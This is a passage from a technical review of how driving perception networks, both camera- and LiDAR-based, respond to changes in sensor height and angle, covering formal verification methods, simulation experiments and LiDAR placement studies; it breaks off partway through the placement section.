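# Verifying driving perception networks against changes in sensor height and viewing angle

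## Sensor mounting, viewpoint and what a guarantee would have to say

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data into information about the scene around a vehicle, such as where the lane runs, how far away the car in front is, or which box encloses a cyclist. The data come mostly from cameras and LiDARs. A LiDAR times the echoes of laser pulses to produce a point cloud, a set of 3D points located relative to the sensor. Engineers train such a network on recordings from sensors fixed at particular heights and angles, often on a single type of vehicle. The network may then run on a van whose camera sits half a metre higher, or on a car whose camera bracket has bent by a degree. Either change alters every image, even when the street is the same. Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, treat this as a separate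 problem from changes of weather, city or camera quality, because only the viewing geometry varies.

Verification aims to prove that a network's output stays acceptable at every mounting in a stated range, while testing measures its performance only at the mountings tried.

### The mounting pose and the flat-road relation

A sensor's mounting pose is its position and orientation on the vehicle, described by six numbers. Height, forward offset and sideways offset give the position. Pitch, yaw and roll give the orientation, where pitch is tilt up or down, yaw is a turn to the left or right, and roll is rotation about the viewing direction. Software stores the pose as extrinsic parameters, usually a rotation matrix R and a translation vector T. Extrinsic calibration measures these parameters. *InCaRPose* (2026), a method for locating cameras inside the cabin, notes that they are commonly defined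 relative to a vehicle coordinate system such as the one in ISO 8855.

A camera also has intrinsic parameters, chiefly its focal length and image centre, which fill a matrix K. In the pinhole model, which Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM3R*, use for their work on camera height, a scene point (X, Y, Z) lands on the pixel (u, v) according to

z · (u, v, 1)ᵀ = K [R | T] (X, Y, Z, 1)ᵀ

where z is the depth of the point. A pixel alone does not determine z, since every point along one ray lands on the same (u, v). On a flat road the ground supplies the missing fact:

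distance = height / tan(angle below the horizon)

Suppose a level camera 1.4 m above the road records the point where a car's tyre meets the asphalt 30 m ahead. That point lies 2.67° below the horizon. If the camera tilts down by 1° and the software does not correct for it, the image shifts upwards, the point appears only 1.67° below the software's assumed horizon, and the computed distance rises to about 48 m. An upward tilt of 1° makes the angle 3.67° and the computed distance about 22 m. Height errors have a smaller effect because the computed distance is proportional to the assumed height. Software that assumes 1.6 m instead of 1.4 m computes about 34 m. Pitch errors matter more at longer distances; at 10 m, the same downward tilt adds only about 1.5 m.

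With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the tyre's contact point is about 47 pixel rows below the horizon, and one degree of pitch shifts it by about 17 rows.

A LiDAR measures range directly, so it does not need this formula to find distance. Its pose still determines where each measured point is placed in the vehicle's frame. A pitch error of 1° raises or lowers a point 50 m ahead by 87 cm, enough to make a patch of road appear at the height of a bonnet. Each beam also leaves at a fixed angle, so the distance at which it meets the road follows the same formula. Mounting the LiDAR higher therefore changes the pattern of points it produces on the same street.

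### Known and unnoticed changes

A manufacturer that puts an existing camera into a new model knows the new pose, and so does a workshop that recalibrates after replacing a windscreen. The difficulty there is whether a network trained at one pose works at another when the software has the right numbers. A knock, a heavy load or a poor repair creates a different difficulty: the pose changes and the stored numbers stay as they were. (A load in the boot tilts the whole body, camera included. The extrinsic parameters remain true relative to the vehicle and become wrong relative to the road.)

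Service instructions are meant to keep changes in camera position from going unnoticed. Tesla's *Vehicle Cameras and Autopilot* tells technicians to clear the stored calibration whenever an external camera's position has changed, because of the risk of unwanted Autopilot behaviour. NVIDIA's *Static Camera Calibration Tutorial* instead requires cameras to be rigidly mounted and not moved afterwards.

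Self-calibration during driving reduces errors in the assumed camera position and angle. NVIDIA's DriveWorks software estimates pitch and yaw by comparing the direction of motion in the images with the motion of the car, and estimates height from tracked points on the ground beside it. It can estimate roll only when the car turns, so a roll error that appears on a straight motorway can persist until the next bend. The effect of an uncorrected error depends on how the vehicle uses the perception output. In a lane-keeping example from the open textbook chapter *Extrinsic Camera Calibration*, a vehicle with uncalibrated pitch and yaw settled about 40 cm from the lane centre, whereas with perfect calibration it stayed within about 5 cm, apart from one brief disturbance.

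### What networks do with the pose

Many networks do not account for the camera's height and pitch. Their training data come from one camera pose, so the weights implicitly assume that pose. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested MonoDepth, a network that estimates depth from one photograph, by pasting cars into street scenes from the KITTI dataset. Moving a car up or down the image changed its estimated distance, but changing only its size had no effect. MonoDepth was therefore relying on something close to the flat-road relation, which requires a known camera height and pitch.

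The network did infer some of the pitch from the image. When van Dijk and de Croon cropped images at different heights to imitate tilts of up to 2–3°, the horizon in the depth estimates moved by 71% of the true shift. It moved by 60% when the car pitched naturally. In the 30 m example, a correction of that size would reduce the estimate after a 1° downward tilt from 48 m to 34 or 35 m.

Other networks receive the pose as an input. Bird's-eye-view networks usually do, because they combine several camera images into an overhead map and must match pixels to patches of ground. Lift-Splat-Shoot, as described in the survey by Bader and colleagues, spreads image features along their viewing rays and uses the calibration to place them on a grid. PETR attaches codes for 3D position to the image features. BEVFormer relies more on learned attention between the map and the images, which Bader and colleagues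 expect to be more sensitive to a change of rig. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) writes the input as a configuration C that lists K, R and the position of every camera, and studies the case where C differs between training and testing. Supplying C does not solve the problem by itself. If C never varied during training, the network may not have learned how its output should depend on C, and if the rig changes unnoticed, the network receives the wrong C.

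The remaining option is to warp each image to a standard view before the network processes it. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that when a camera only rotates, the mapping between the two views does not depend on how far away things are. In that case the warp works for any scene, and only the strip that was outside the original image is missing. Raising a camera by ΔH, however, moves a point at depth z by f·ΔH/z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. If ΔH is 20 cm and f is 1,000 pixels, the point moves 20 pixels at 10 m and 4 pixels at 50 m, so the right warp requires the depths the network is supposed to find. Kumar and colleagues report that a warp that assumes constant depth fails under large height changes. *CoIn3D* (2026) adds that cropping images discards texture, and that resizing them produces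 images of unequal shape that a computer cannot process efficiently in one batch.

### The guarantee

Whichever design a manufacturer chooses, the statement worth proving has the same form. For every scene state s in a set S and every pose change κ in a range B,

|f(g(s, κ)) − λ(s)| ≤ ε

The formulation adapts the one in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) and adds an explicit pose change. The state s describes the relevant part of the world, such as the position of a car ahead on a straight road. The pose change κ is a list of up to six numbers, and B is the pose range, say pitch within ±1° and height within ±5 cm. The function g is the observation process, a mathematical model of how a state and a pose produce sensor data. The network is f. The ground truth λ(s) is the right answer for state s, such as a distance of 30 m, and ε is the error the rest of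 the system can tolerate. All of these except f make up the specification, a precise statement of which inputs count and which outputs are acceptable for them.

λ(s) does not depend on κ, because the distance from the bumper to the car ahead does not change when a camera tilts. If the network must report the position of its own camera, as in Yang and Rinard's example, s has to include the pose. If the network also receives a pose c as input, the first term becomes f(g(s, κ), c). Here c equals κ after a known change but keeps its old value after an unnoticed one, in which case the proof has to cover the mismatch between c and κ.

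Some guarantees are impossible for any network. If the only usable clue to distance in an image is one contact point 2.67° below the assumed horizon, and the pitch is uncertain by ±1°, the true distance may be anything from 22 to 48 m. Any single estimate the network returns can then be wrong by at least 13 m, so no error bound ε below 13 m is provable. Only further clues in the image, such as a visible horizon or converging lane lines, can lower this limit. Yang and Rinard's definition allows for this because it measures the error at an input against every state that could have produced that input.

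A test set cannot establish the statement, because it is finite and the states and poses form a continuum. Ten values for each of the six pose numbers already make a million poses per scene, and the network may still fail at poses between them. In practice, coverage is worse because two standard driving datasets, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, have fixed sensor configurations, as Bader and colleagues observe. Accuracy on such a dataset is evidence about κ = 0 but provides almost no evidence about the rest of B.

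Specifying a property can be harder than proving it. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) studied an Audi network that computes the next waypoint from camera images and should never suggest steering far left when the road bends right. Nobody can express "the road bends right" as constraints on millions of pixel values. Without that condition, and with every pixel allowed any value, the analysis always found counterexamples, but they were images without texture that experts rejected as irrelevant. Changes in camera pose are easier to specify because geometry provides at least part of g, the function from pose to image, in closed form. Geometry does not determine the appearance of the scene, however, and a guarantee applies to a real vehicle only to the extent that g resembles the real camera.

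### Robustness and correctness

Much of the literature proves only robustness, which is weaker than the inequality above. Robustness means that the output does not change over the pose range, so f(g(s, κ)) equals f(g(s, 0)) for every κ in B. Correctness also requires a comparison with the truth, because the output must stay within ε of it. A network that outputs "30 m" for every image is robust but useless. Yang and Rinard object that in robustness proofs the right answer is known only for the labelled image at the centre of each region.

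The gap is smaller for classification than for distances. A stop sign has the same label from every angle, so if the network classifies the original photograph correctly and its output provably does not change, it is correct over the whole range for that photograph. Durand and colleagues count only such cases as robust. The guarantee does not extend to any other photograph. Distance estimates should not be required to stay strictly constant anyway, and some drift within ε is acceptable.

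### How a verifier reaches a verdict

A method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and a certificate from an unsound method is worthless. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete method may also answer "unknown", which wastes effort and can leave a true property uncertified. Statistical methods such as randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, produce certificates with a small stated probability of error.

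The basic technique in current tools is bound propagation: computing guaranteed limits on the output by passing limits on the input through each layer. Take one input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons of the common ReLU type, which replace negative values by zero:

- a = max(0, 2x)
- b = max(0, 2x − 1)
- output y = a − b

The property to prove is y ≥ 0. Bounding each neuron separately gives 0 ≤ a ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 1, so −1 ≤ y ≤ 2. These bounds are sound but too loose to prove the property. The value y = −1 would require a = 0 and b = 1 for the same x, and no such x exists.

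One remedy is branch and bound, which splits the input range into pieces. For x up to 0.5, b is zero and y lies between 0 and 1. For x above 0.5, a is at least 1 and b is at most 1, so y is at least 0 and the property holds on both pieces. The other remedy is linear bound propagation, which keeps each bound as a function of x. On the full range, a equals 2x exactly and b never exceeds x, so y ≥ 2x − x = x ≥ 0, and the range does not need to be split.

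The strongest tools at the annual competition for neural network verifiers have come to combine the two, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). One of them, α,β-CROWN, won again in 2026. Completeness still takes a lot of computing time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of α,β-CROWN on small image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, the tool left 2,994 of 60,000 questions unresolved.

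A verifier can also give wrong answers when its method is sound but its implementation is not. In the main track of the 2025 competition, under its stricter rules, Kaulen and colleagues counted five wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and two for CORA, both serious tools. They counted 55 for SobolBox, whose developer calls its proofs unsound. Rounding can also affect results, and the same counterexample sometimes broke a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. Ladner and colleagues note that many algorithms implicitly assume exact real arithmetic, while networks run on rounded numbers.

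### Why limits on single pixels describe a moved camera badly

Most verification work on images allows each pixel to change independently by a small amount, often between 1 and 8 grey levels out of 255. This is a reasonable model of sensor noise, but tilting the camera can change pixels by much more. In the synthetic road scene that Yang and Rinard use, the asphalt has brightness 0.3 and the side line 1.0, so a pixel changes by 0.7, or about 178 grey levels, when the line moves onto it. Limits wide enough to include that change let the pixel take almost any value.

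The wide limits matter more because they also discard how pixels change together. For example, suppose a line one pixel wide slides from pixel q to its neighbour p as the tilt κ goes from 0 to 1, with p = 0.3 + 0.7κ and q = 1.0 − 0.7κ. Their sum is 1.3 at every tilt, so a detector that reports a line whenever the sum exceeds 1 is always right. Separate limits only confine each pixel to between 0.3 and 1.0. They allow a sum of 0.6, which is an image with no line, so the proof fails because of an image that no tilt can produce. The same information is lost in the two-neuron example, but here the loss occurs at every edge in the image.

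The competition's MetaRoom benchmark shows how far this restricts the result. It takes real camera motion through a dense indoor point cloud and converts it into a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. Ladner and colleagues give typical pose ranges of 0.01 mm and 0.00025°, on images of 32 by 56 pixels. A range of one degree would be 4,000 times as large as the typical angular range.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, criticize pixel limits for missing the low-dimensional structure of many real effects. A pose change has at most six degrees of freedom, however many pixels it alters. Durand and colleagues preserve this structure by keeping κ as the variable and bounding each pixel by functions of κ, so that when one pixel brightens, the verifier can still account for which others must darken. This requires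 a formula for how each pixel changes as the camera moves. Such a formula is simple to obtain for a painted synthetic road, manageable for a photographed flat surface, and difficult once objects can hide one another.

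## Experiments on how camera height and angle affect driving perception

Most of what researchers know about the effects of moving a camera comes from experiments, which are simpler than proofs. They train a network at one camera pose, move the camera and measure the accuracy again. Because few real recordings show the same street from several mounting positions, nearly all the experiments use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, or real footage that software has re-rendered from a new position.

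### Early tests on unfamiliar rigs

*Lift, Splat, Shoot* (Philion and Fidler, 2020) presents a bird's-eye-view network designed for any arrangement of cameras. For each pixel, the network outputs a list of features and a probability for every depth from 4 to 45 m, in steps of 1 m. It places a copy of the features at each depth along the pixel's viewing ray, weighted by that depth's probability. A fixed geometric calculation, which needs no training, uses the camera's pose (its extrinsic parameters) to locate the copies relative to the car. The network then adds up the copies in each vertical column above a 50 cm square of ground.

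They trained the network on nuScenes and tested it on recordings from Lyft cars, whose cameras are entirely different. They measured intersection over union (IoU), the area where predicted and real cars overlap divided by the area that either covers. The network reached 21.4% for cars, against 43.1% for the same design trained on Lyft's own data. An ordinary convolutional network without the geometric step reached 7.0%, against 30.7% when trained on Lyft's data. The geometric step clearly helped, but the network still lost about half its accuracy. This test cannot isolate how much of that loss came from the cameras because, as Bader and colleagues point out, switching datasets also changes the scenes and their appearance.

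Philion and Fidler also added errors to the extrinsic parameters at test time. A network trained on exact parameters performed best when the errors were small, since its later layers could rely on where the features were placed, but a network trained on heavily perturbed parameters performed better when the errors were large.

### Moving one camera in simulation

Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, isolated the effect of camera pose by rendering CARLA scenes from 36 viewpoints of a single front camera. They varied pitch and yaw over ±20° in steps of 4°, and raised the camera by up to 76 cm in steps of about 8 cm. They also trained a separate network on images from each viewpoint to measure the accuracy attainable there.

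They tested two designs, Lift-Splat-Shoot and Cross View Transformers (CVT), which takes the camera parameters as a learned input instead of computing positions from them. They trained each model on 25,000 images from one camera pose and tested it on 5,000 images per viewpoint from a different map. Both lost accuracy quickly, even under small viewpoint changes. In one example, a 10° change in pitch cut CVT's IoU by 17%. Changing the yaw rotated Lift-Splat-Shoot's predicted map by the same angle, so rotating the output back recovered much of the lost accuracy. No such correction exists for pitch or height.

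Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of camera height on networks that draw 3D boxes around vehicles from one image. They trained one such detector, GUP Net, at car height in the CARLA simulator. A box counted as correct only if it overlapped the true one by at least 70%. Average precision, which penalises both missed and false detections, fell from 53.8% to 9.5% when the camera was 70 cm lower and to 7.2% when it was 76 cm higher. Detectors trained at those heights scored 71.0% and 62.3% on the same views, so the new views were not inherently harder.

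Most of the loss in precision came from errors in estimated depth. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the detector's depth estimates with the true values, precision recovered to 34.8% at the lower height and 39.0% at the higher one. Objects appear lower in the image from a raised camera, and a network trained at one height has learned, as MonoDepth had, that lower objects are nearer. It therefore underestimates depth from a raised camera, by 0.63 m on average, and overestimates it from a lowered one, by 0.53 m. These errors are small, but they can be enough to bring a predicted box below the required 70% overlap.

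Kumar and colleagues average this estimate with a second one, computed from the flat-road relation and the correct new height. They argue that the second estimate errs in the opposite direction, and their measurements support this. Their derivation is weaker because it treats one term, the height change divided by the depth, as negligible. With that term included, the flat-road formula gives exactly the right depth at every height, so the measured errors more likely arise because the network misplaces the point where the vehicle touches the road. Averaging brought the mean depth error to within 10 cm of zero, but errors for individual vehicles can still be large when the mean is small, and precision reached only 19.5% and 27.3%.

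### Why the correct new pose may not be enough

Klinghoffer and colleagues tested whether a network can cope with a moved camera if it receives the camera's true extrinsic parameters. They took a CVT network trained on 30,000 real images from one camera pose and tested it on images from NVIDIA's DRIVE Sim simulator, supplying either the correct new parameters or the outdated ones from training. The last column gives the result of retraining on synthesised views, a remedy described below.

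| Camera change | IoU, correct new parameters | IoU, old parameters | IoU after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 17.0% | – |
| Pitch −10° | 1.4% | 7.8% | 16.5% |
| Pitch −5° | 3.7% | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Pitch +5° | 1.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Lengthwise shift 1.5 m | 1.7% | 15.6% | 17.4% |
| Height +0.2 m | 9.4% | 17.5% | 17.7% |
| Height +0.8 m | 0.3% | 17.0% | 21.4% |

The outdated parameters gave better results than the updated ones for every change of pose. The real training data contained small calibration differences, so CVT learned to use the parameters, but only within a narrow range. Raising the camera by 80 cm put them far outside that range. In the earlier CARLA experiment, the parameters never varied and CVT learned to ignore them, so the unfamiliar images alone caused the drop in performance.

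The old parameters help diagnose the problem but do not solve it, because they describe the camera before it moved. At +0.8 m they appear to restore full accuracy, but the retrained network reached 21.4% from that height. All the scores are low, partly because the network was trained on real images and tested on simulated ones, which lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points even when the camera pose did not change.

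Other ways of supplying the pose also require training images that vary with it. Kumar and colleagues gave GUP Net a Plücker embedding, which encodes each pixel's viewing ray. With training data from a single height, precision was 8.4% at the lower test height and 10.1% at the higher one, about as bad as without the embedding. Klinghoffer and colleagues rotated the extrinsic parameters and the labels together during training but left the images unchanged. IoU reached 12.6% at a pitch of −10° but only 2.8% at +5°.

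### Synthesised training views

View synthesis produces such images without another drive. The method of Klinghoffer and colleagues has four steps:

1. A network estimates the depth of each pixel in a recorded image.
2. Software stretches a mesh over the scene at those depths and colours it with the image.
3. It renders the mesh from the pose of the new camera.
4. The perception network trains on a mixture of original and rendered images. The overhead labels stay the same, because the cars on the road have not moved.

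The depth network was trained by rendering each video frame from its neighbours and penalising differences from the real frame, with LiDAR measurements as a further check on depth. Retraining on the rendered views recovered 14.7 percentage points of IoU on average. Mixtures with 25% or 50% rendered images worked best. Using only rendered images worked less well, probably because of flaws in the rendering. The published scores are slightly inflated because they use the best of the three mixtures for each pose.

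*VR-Drive* (Cho, Kang et al., 2025) adds view synthesis to an end-to-end driving network, which turns camera images directly into a planned path. In a single pass, the network predicts a 3D scene from the images, made of many small, soft-edged blobs, each with a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. During training, it can then render the scene from a randomly chosen camera pose. An extra training penalty pulls the features of objects in the rendered view towards those in the original view. A memory of recent objects mixes information from different viewpoints.

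For testing, Cho and colleagues reconstructed 146 nuScenes sequences and rendered them with five camera shifts. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds. DiffusionDrive and VAD are earlier planners trained only on the original views. The last two rows come from a later study that used the same benchmark.

| Planner | No shift | Pitch +5° | Pitch −10° | Height +1.0 m | Height −0.7 m | Lengthwise +1.0 m |
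|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.72 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.46 | 1.21 | 1.57 |
| VR-Drive | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| World4Drive | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 5.01 | 7.10 |
| World4Drive with 3D priors | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 6.61 |

Path distance is a poor measure of perception. AD-MLP, a planner that uses the car's own motion and no images, scored 0.29 m in every condition and beat all the others. Collision rates are more informative. Raising the camera by 1 m increased the collision rate of DiffusionDrive's planned paths from 0.08% to 0.81%, and that of VR-Drive's from 0.06% to 0.11%.

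Cho and colleagues also tested the networks' driving in CARLA, where AD-MLP had a driving score of 13.6 out of 100. Without the new components, their own planner's score fell from 76.5 at the original pose to an average of 48.3 over the five shifts. With the components, it scored 84.0 at the original pose and averaged 88.3 over the shifts.

The random training poses originally covered all five test shifts. When Cho and colleagues narrowed the training range so that every test shift lay outside it, the average path distance over the shifted views rose from 0.68 m to 0.82 m. The same planner without the new components had averaged 0.91 m, so well over half of the improvement disappeared, although they describe performance as consistent across the ranges. They acknowledge that VR-Drive depends on accurate calibration, so the results apply to a known change of pose and not to a camera mount that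 has slipped unnoticed.

Training on more varied rigs does not guarantee transfer to new ones either. Bader and colleagues rendered the same CARLA scenes with 14 camera rigs and trained a BEVFusion detector on a mixture of data from six of them. On three rigs outside the mixture, its precision was 38%, 48% and 71% below that of detectors trained on those rigs. The mixture contained no more images than a single-rig dataset, so a larger mixture might do better.

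### 3D positions computed from depth

The April 2026 study *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* tried to do without extra training views. It extends World4Drive, a planner that learns mostly without human labels. A large pretrained network called DA3 first estimates the depth D of each pixel (u, v). The software then computes the pixel's position in the vehicle's frame:

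p = R(K⁻¹(u, v, 1)ᵀ · D) + d

Here R is the camera's orientation, d its position and K its intrinsic matrix. The planner encodes p as a list of numbers and adds it to the image features at that pixel. A second module lets the planner use DA3's internal features, which contain information about the scene's geometry. DA3 stays unchanged during training.

The additions cut the distance between the planned and human paths from 5.01 m to 0.90 m for the lowered camera and from 1.06 m to 0.63 m for the raised one. Most of the improvement came from the second module. Switching to DA3's depth estimates without it made results worse under four of the five shifts, and the distance for the raised camera rose to 4.58 m. Neither addition corrected for the lengthwise shift, where the planned paths were still 6.61 m from the human path on average and 5.21% of them led to collisions.

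The cause was the use of the correct camera position to compute p. When the researchers kept the shifted images but computed p with the old extrinsic parameters, the path distance dropped to 0.51 m and the collision rate to 0.29%. Restoring the old values for the four side cameras alone brought the distance down to 1.30 m. During training, each part of a side camera's image had always come with much the same range of 3D positions, and a metre's shift replaced them with positions that had not appeared there in training. VR-Drive, which was trained on many combinations of image and pose, scored 0.72 m under the same shift.

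### A shared virtual camera

*UniDrive* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) transforms the camera images so that the network always works from the same set of virtual cameras. It first treats each pixel of a virtual image as a point on the road and computes the point's position from the camera height. If that position lies beyond a set distance, it places the point on a roughly cylindrical surface at that distance instead. It then projects the point into the real cameras, copies the colour there and blends the colours where two cameras overlap. An automatic search chooses virtual camera poses that keep the projection error small across all the rigs in use.

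The assumed depth is the weak point, as in any warp between cameras at different positions. For example, the warp treats the back of a van 10 m ahead as road, so it puts those pixels in the wrong place.

Li and colleagues tested the virtual-camera method in CARLA with a camera-only version of BEVFusion. The unmodified detector, trained on six cameras with a 60° field of view, scored 69.3% on its own rig and between 0.4% and 17.3% on seven others. With virtual cameras, it scored 64.6% on its own rig and between 58.9% and 65.7% on the others. Much of this gain comes from handling differences in lenses rather than mounting, because the unmodified detector lost only 3 to 6 percentage points between two rigs that each had six 80° cameras in different places. In a separate test, Li and colleagues trained with cameras at a height of 1.6 m and tested at 1.4, 1.8 and 2.5 m. They report a drop of more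 than 10% without virtual cameras and 3.0% with them.

Kumar and colleagues found almost no benefit when they applied the warping idea to GUP Net, so a warp that works for one network evidently needs retesting on another. Precision was 10.7% for the lowered camera and 5.5% for the raised one, compared with 9.5% and 7.2% without any remedy. Tuning the assumed distance to the dataset increased precision to 12.3% for the raised camera but hardly changed it for the lowered one. The untuned warp also brought no clear gain at a required overlap of 50%, so the strict overlap rule does not explain the failure. The two teams used different detectors, and Kumar and colleagues describe their version as placing objects at a fixed 50 m, whereas Li and colleagues treat nearby pixels as road.

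### Height compared with pitch

Changes in camera pitch and height can be compared by how far they shift points in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, 5° of pitch shifts the whole scene, moving points near the image centre by about 87 rows at any distance. Raising the same camera by 80 cm mainly affects nearby objects, since it shifts a point by 80 rows at 10 m but by only 16 rows at 50 m.

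Klinghoffer and colleagues' results broadly fit this geometry when the camera parameters keep their old values. Adding 5° of pitch more than halved CVT's IoU, while adding 0.8 m of height left it unchanged. With the correct new parameters, the height change was instead the most damaging of all the changes tested. Lift-Splat-Shoot tolerated height changes better than pitch changes for a different reason. It sums each vertical column, which discards most of the information about height.

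The planners differ in which camera change degrades them most. VAD's performance dropped most at a pitch of −10° and barely changed with height, while DiffusionDrive did worse under both height changes than under either pitch change. The direction of the change also matters. In Cho and colleagues' CARLA driving test, the planner TCP scored 92.7 at its original pose, 88.5 with the camera 1 m higher, and zero with the camera 0.7 m lower.

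Bader and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the loss of accuracy from the differences between two rigs. For three of four detectors, it gave camera position a larger weight than rotation, but the weights multiply raw distances and raw angles, so their sizes are not directly comparable. When the researchers removed the position term, the formula's ranking of unfamiliar rigs got much worse for only one of those three detectors, PETR. Removing the rotation term made almost no difference for any of the three. A manufacturer therefore cannot apply a height or pitch tolerance from one network to another.

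### Poses between the tested ones

The failures are solid evidence, because one bad pose is enough to disprove a claim that a network works over the whole range. Good results at tested poses are weaker evidence. Klinghoffer and colleagues trained networks on pairs of pitch angles and found an average IoU of 14.9% at angles between the two and 14.8% at angles outside them. These averages suggest that accuracy does not drop sharply between neighbouring poses, but they cover only a few angles, 5° apart, and combine thousands of images. A network could miss every car in one street at 2° and barely change the average. Neither this experiment nor the five shifts tested by Cho and colleagues included roll, and only five of the 36 CARLA viewpoints combined a change in pitch with a change in height.

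Searching for the worst distortions finds much worse cases than fixed or random tests do. In *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an optimiser to search for the geometric distortions, colour shifts and motion blur that most damage a detector's output. Of the ten bird's-eye-view networks they tested, PolarFormer was the most robust, while BEVDet's precision fell to zero. The distortions alter the image and may not match any possible camera mounting, so the result does not identify the camera pose at which BEVDet performs worst. A search restricted to possible mountings could find dangerous ones, but finding none would not prove that none exist.

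## Experiments on LiDAR height and placement

Moving a LiDAR changes both the coordinates of the points it measures and the surfaces its beams hit, and software can correct only the coordinates. If the sensor rises by 30 cm, every point it measures is 30 cm lower relative to it, and software that knows about the change can add the 30 cm back. But some beams that used to hit a car's bonnet now pass over it, and correcting the coordinates cannot supply points that the sensor never measured.

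Tilting a LiDAR also changes both the coordinates of the points and what the beams hit. Rotating a recorded point cloud reproduces only the change in coordinates, so statistical certificates for rotated point clouds describe a tilted sensor only approximately. A proof about a simulated LiDAR facing a road sign can instead recalculate where each beam lands.

### Blind zones and shadows

If a LiDAR is at height h and its steepest beam points θmax below the horizontal, the flat-road relation gives the radius r of the blind zone around it:

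r = h / tan(θmax)

On a flat road, the radius of the blind zone around a LiDAR sensor equals the sensor's height divided by the tangent of its steepest beam's downward angle. Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, apply this formula to a 128-beam sensor whose steepest beam points 24.85° down. The blind zone has a radius of 3.24 m when the sensor is 1.5 m above the road and 5.40 m when it is 2.5 m above. The same formula gives the distance at which every other downward beam meets the road, so raising the sensor from 1.5 m to 2.5 m increases the radius of every ring of points on the road by two thirds.

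A tilt makes the blind zone lopsided. If the same sensor, 1.5 m up, pitches forward by 5°, its steepest beam points 29.85° down in front and 19.85° down behind. The blind zone shrinks to 2.6 m in front and grows to 4.2 m behind. The points where shallower beams meet the road move much further. A beam that points 1° down meets the road 86 m ahead, and a forward tilt of just 1° moves that point to 43 m.

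Raising the sensor shortens the shadows behind objects. If the far edge of a car's roof is at height c and horizontal distance d from a sensor at height h, the beam that just clears the edge lands d·c / (h − c) behind the car. Cui and colleagues measured a shadow of about 10.0 m with the sensor at 1.5 m and 4.6 m with it at 2.5 m. The formula correctly predicts that the shadow shortens, but not by how much. For a car 1.45 m tall whose roof ends 4 m from the sensor, it gives 5.5 m with the sensor at 2.5 m and more than 100 m with it at 1.5 m, barely above the roof. Beams passing through the car's windows, or a verge rising behind it, could explain why the shadow measured at 1.5 m was so much shorter.

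### Point counts at two heights

Cui and colleagues mounted their sensors on a bracket beside a campus road. They recorded a car driving past at 30 km/h with four LiDARs of 16, 32, 80 and 128 beams, each at both heights. Far from the sensor, the number of points on the car hardly changed. Close to it, the number fell sharply for the 80- and 128-beam sensors.

The cause is the spacing of the beams. The 80- and 128-beam sensors each concentrate 50 beams in the 5° just below the horizontal, where distant traffic appears. From a height of 1.5 m, a car 1.45 m tall and 7.5 m away extends from almost level to about 11° down, so it fills that band. From 2.5 m, it extends from about 8° to 18° down and lies entirely below the band. Cui and colleagues calculate that raising the sensor reduces the number of beams crossing the car from 72 to 7 for both sensors, but only from 12 to 9 for the evenly spaced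 32-beam model. At 60 m, however, the extra metre changes the angle by only about 1°, so the car stays within the dense band.

In one pair of scans of a car 8 m away, the 128-beam sensor recorded 5,911 points from the lower position and 507 from the higher one. Over a whole right-angle bend, the 128-beam sensor's median count fell from 3,248 at the lower position to 611 at the higher one, while the 32-beam sensor's rose from 254 to 332. A height tolerance for one LiDAR model may therefore be wrong for another, even if both are mounted in the same place on the same vehicle.

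Fewer points do not always cause a detector to miss a car. This benchmark cannot show how often they do, because Cui and colleagues trained and tested their detectors only on recordings from 1.5 m. The same geometry applies to a LiDAR on a car roof, but the roof and bonnet also block some of the downward beams.

### The best placement for a retrained network

A manufacturer designing a new vehicle can collect data with each candidate placement and train a separate network on each dataset. The two best-known placement studies address this situation.

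In *Investigating the Impact of Multi-LiDAR Placement on Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2021) simulated four 16-beam LiDARs on a car in CARLA. They copied their arrangements from companies' test vehicles: stacked at the centre of the roof, in a line across it, in a trapezoid, or in a pyramid with one sensor raised. They kept traffic and routes the same and collected about 45,000 scans with each arrangement. They then fine-tuned detectors already trained on KITTI on the data from each arrangement.

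For cars, the average precision of the PointRCNN detector ranged from 38.5% with the central stack to 48.3% with the line. The study's headline figure of up to 10% refers to this difference in percentage points. Another detector, PV-RCNN, varied by only about 5 points and did best with the pyramid. For vans and cyclists, PointRCNN did best with the central stack, its worst arrangement for cars. Tilting the pyramid's side sensors about their roll axis lowered PointRCNN's precision for cars from 44.3% to 36.9%, even though it had trained on data from the tilted sensors. Hu and colleagues limited the number of points per scan to make the task hard, so the differences may be smaller with denser sensors.

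Because training a network for every candidate is slow, Hu and colleagues also proposed a score that needs no training. Li, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LiDAR Placement Optimized for 3D Scene Understanding?*, refined it and used it to search for better placements, in a system called Place3D. The procedure has four steps:

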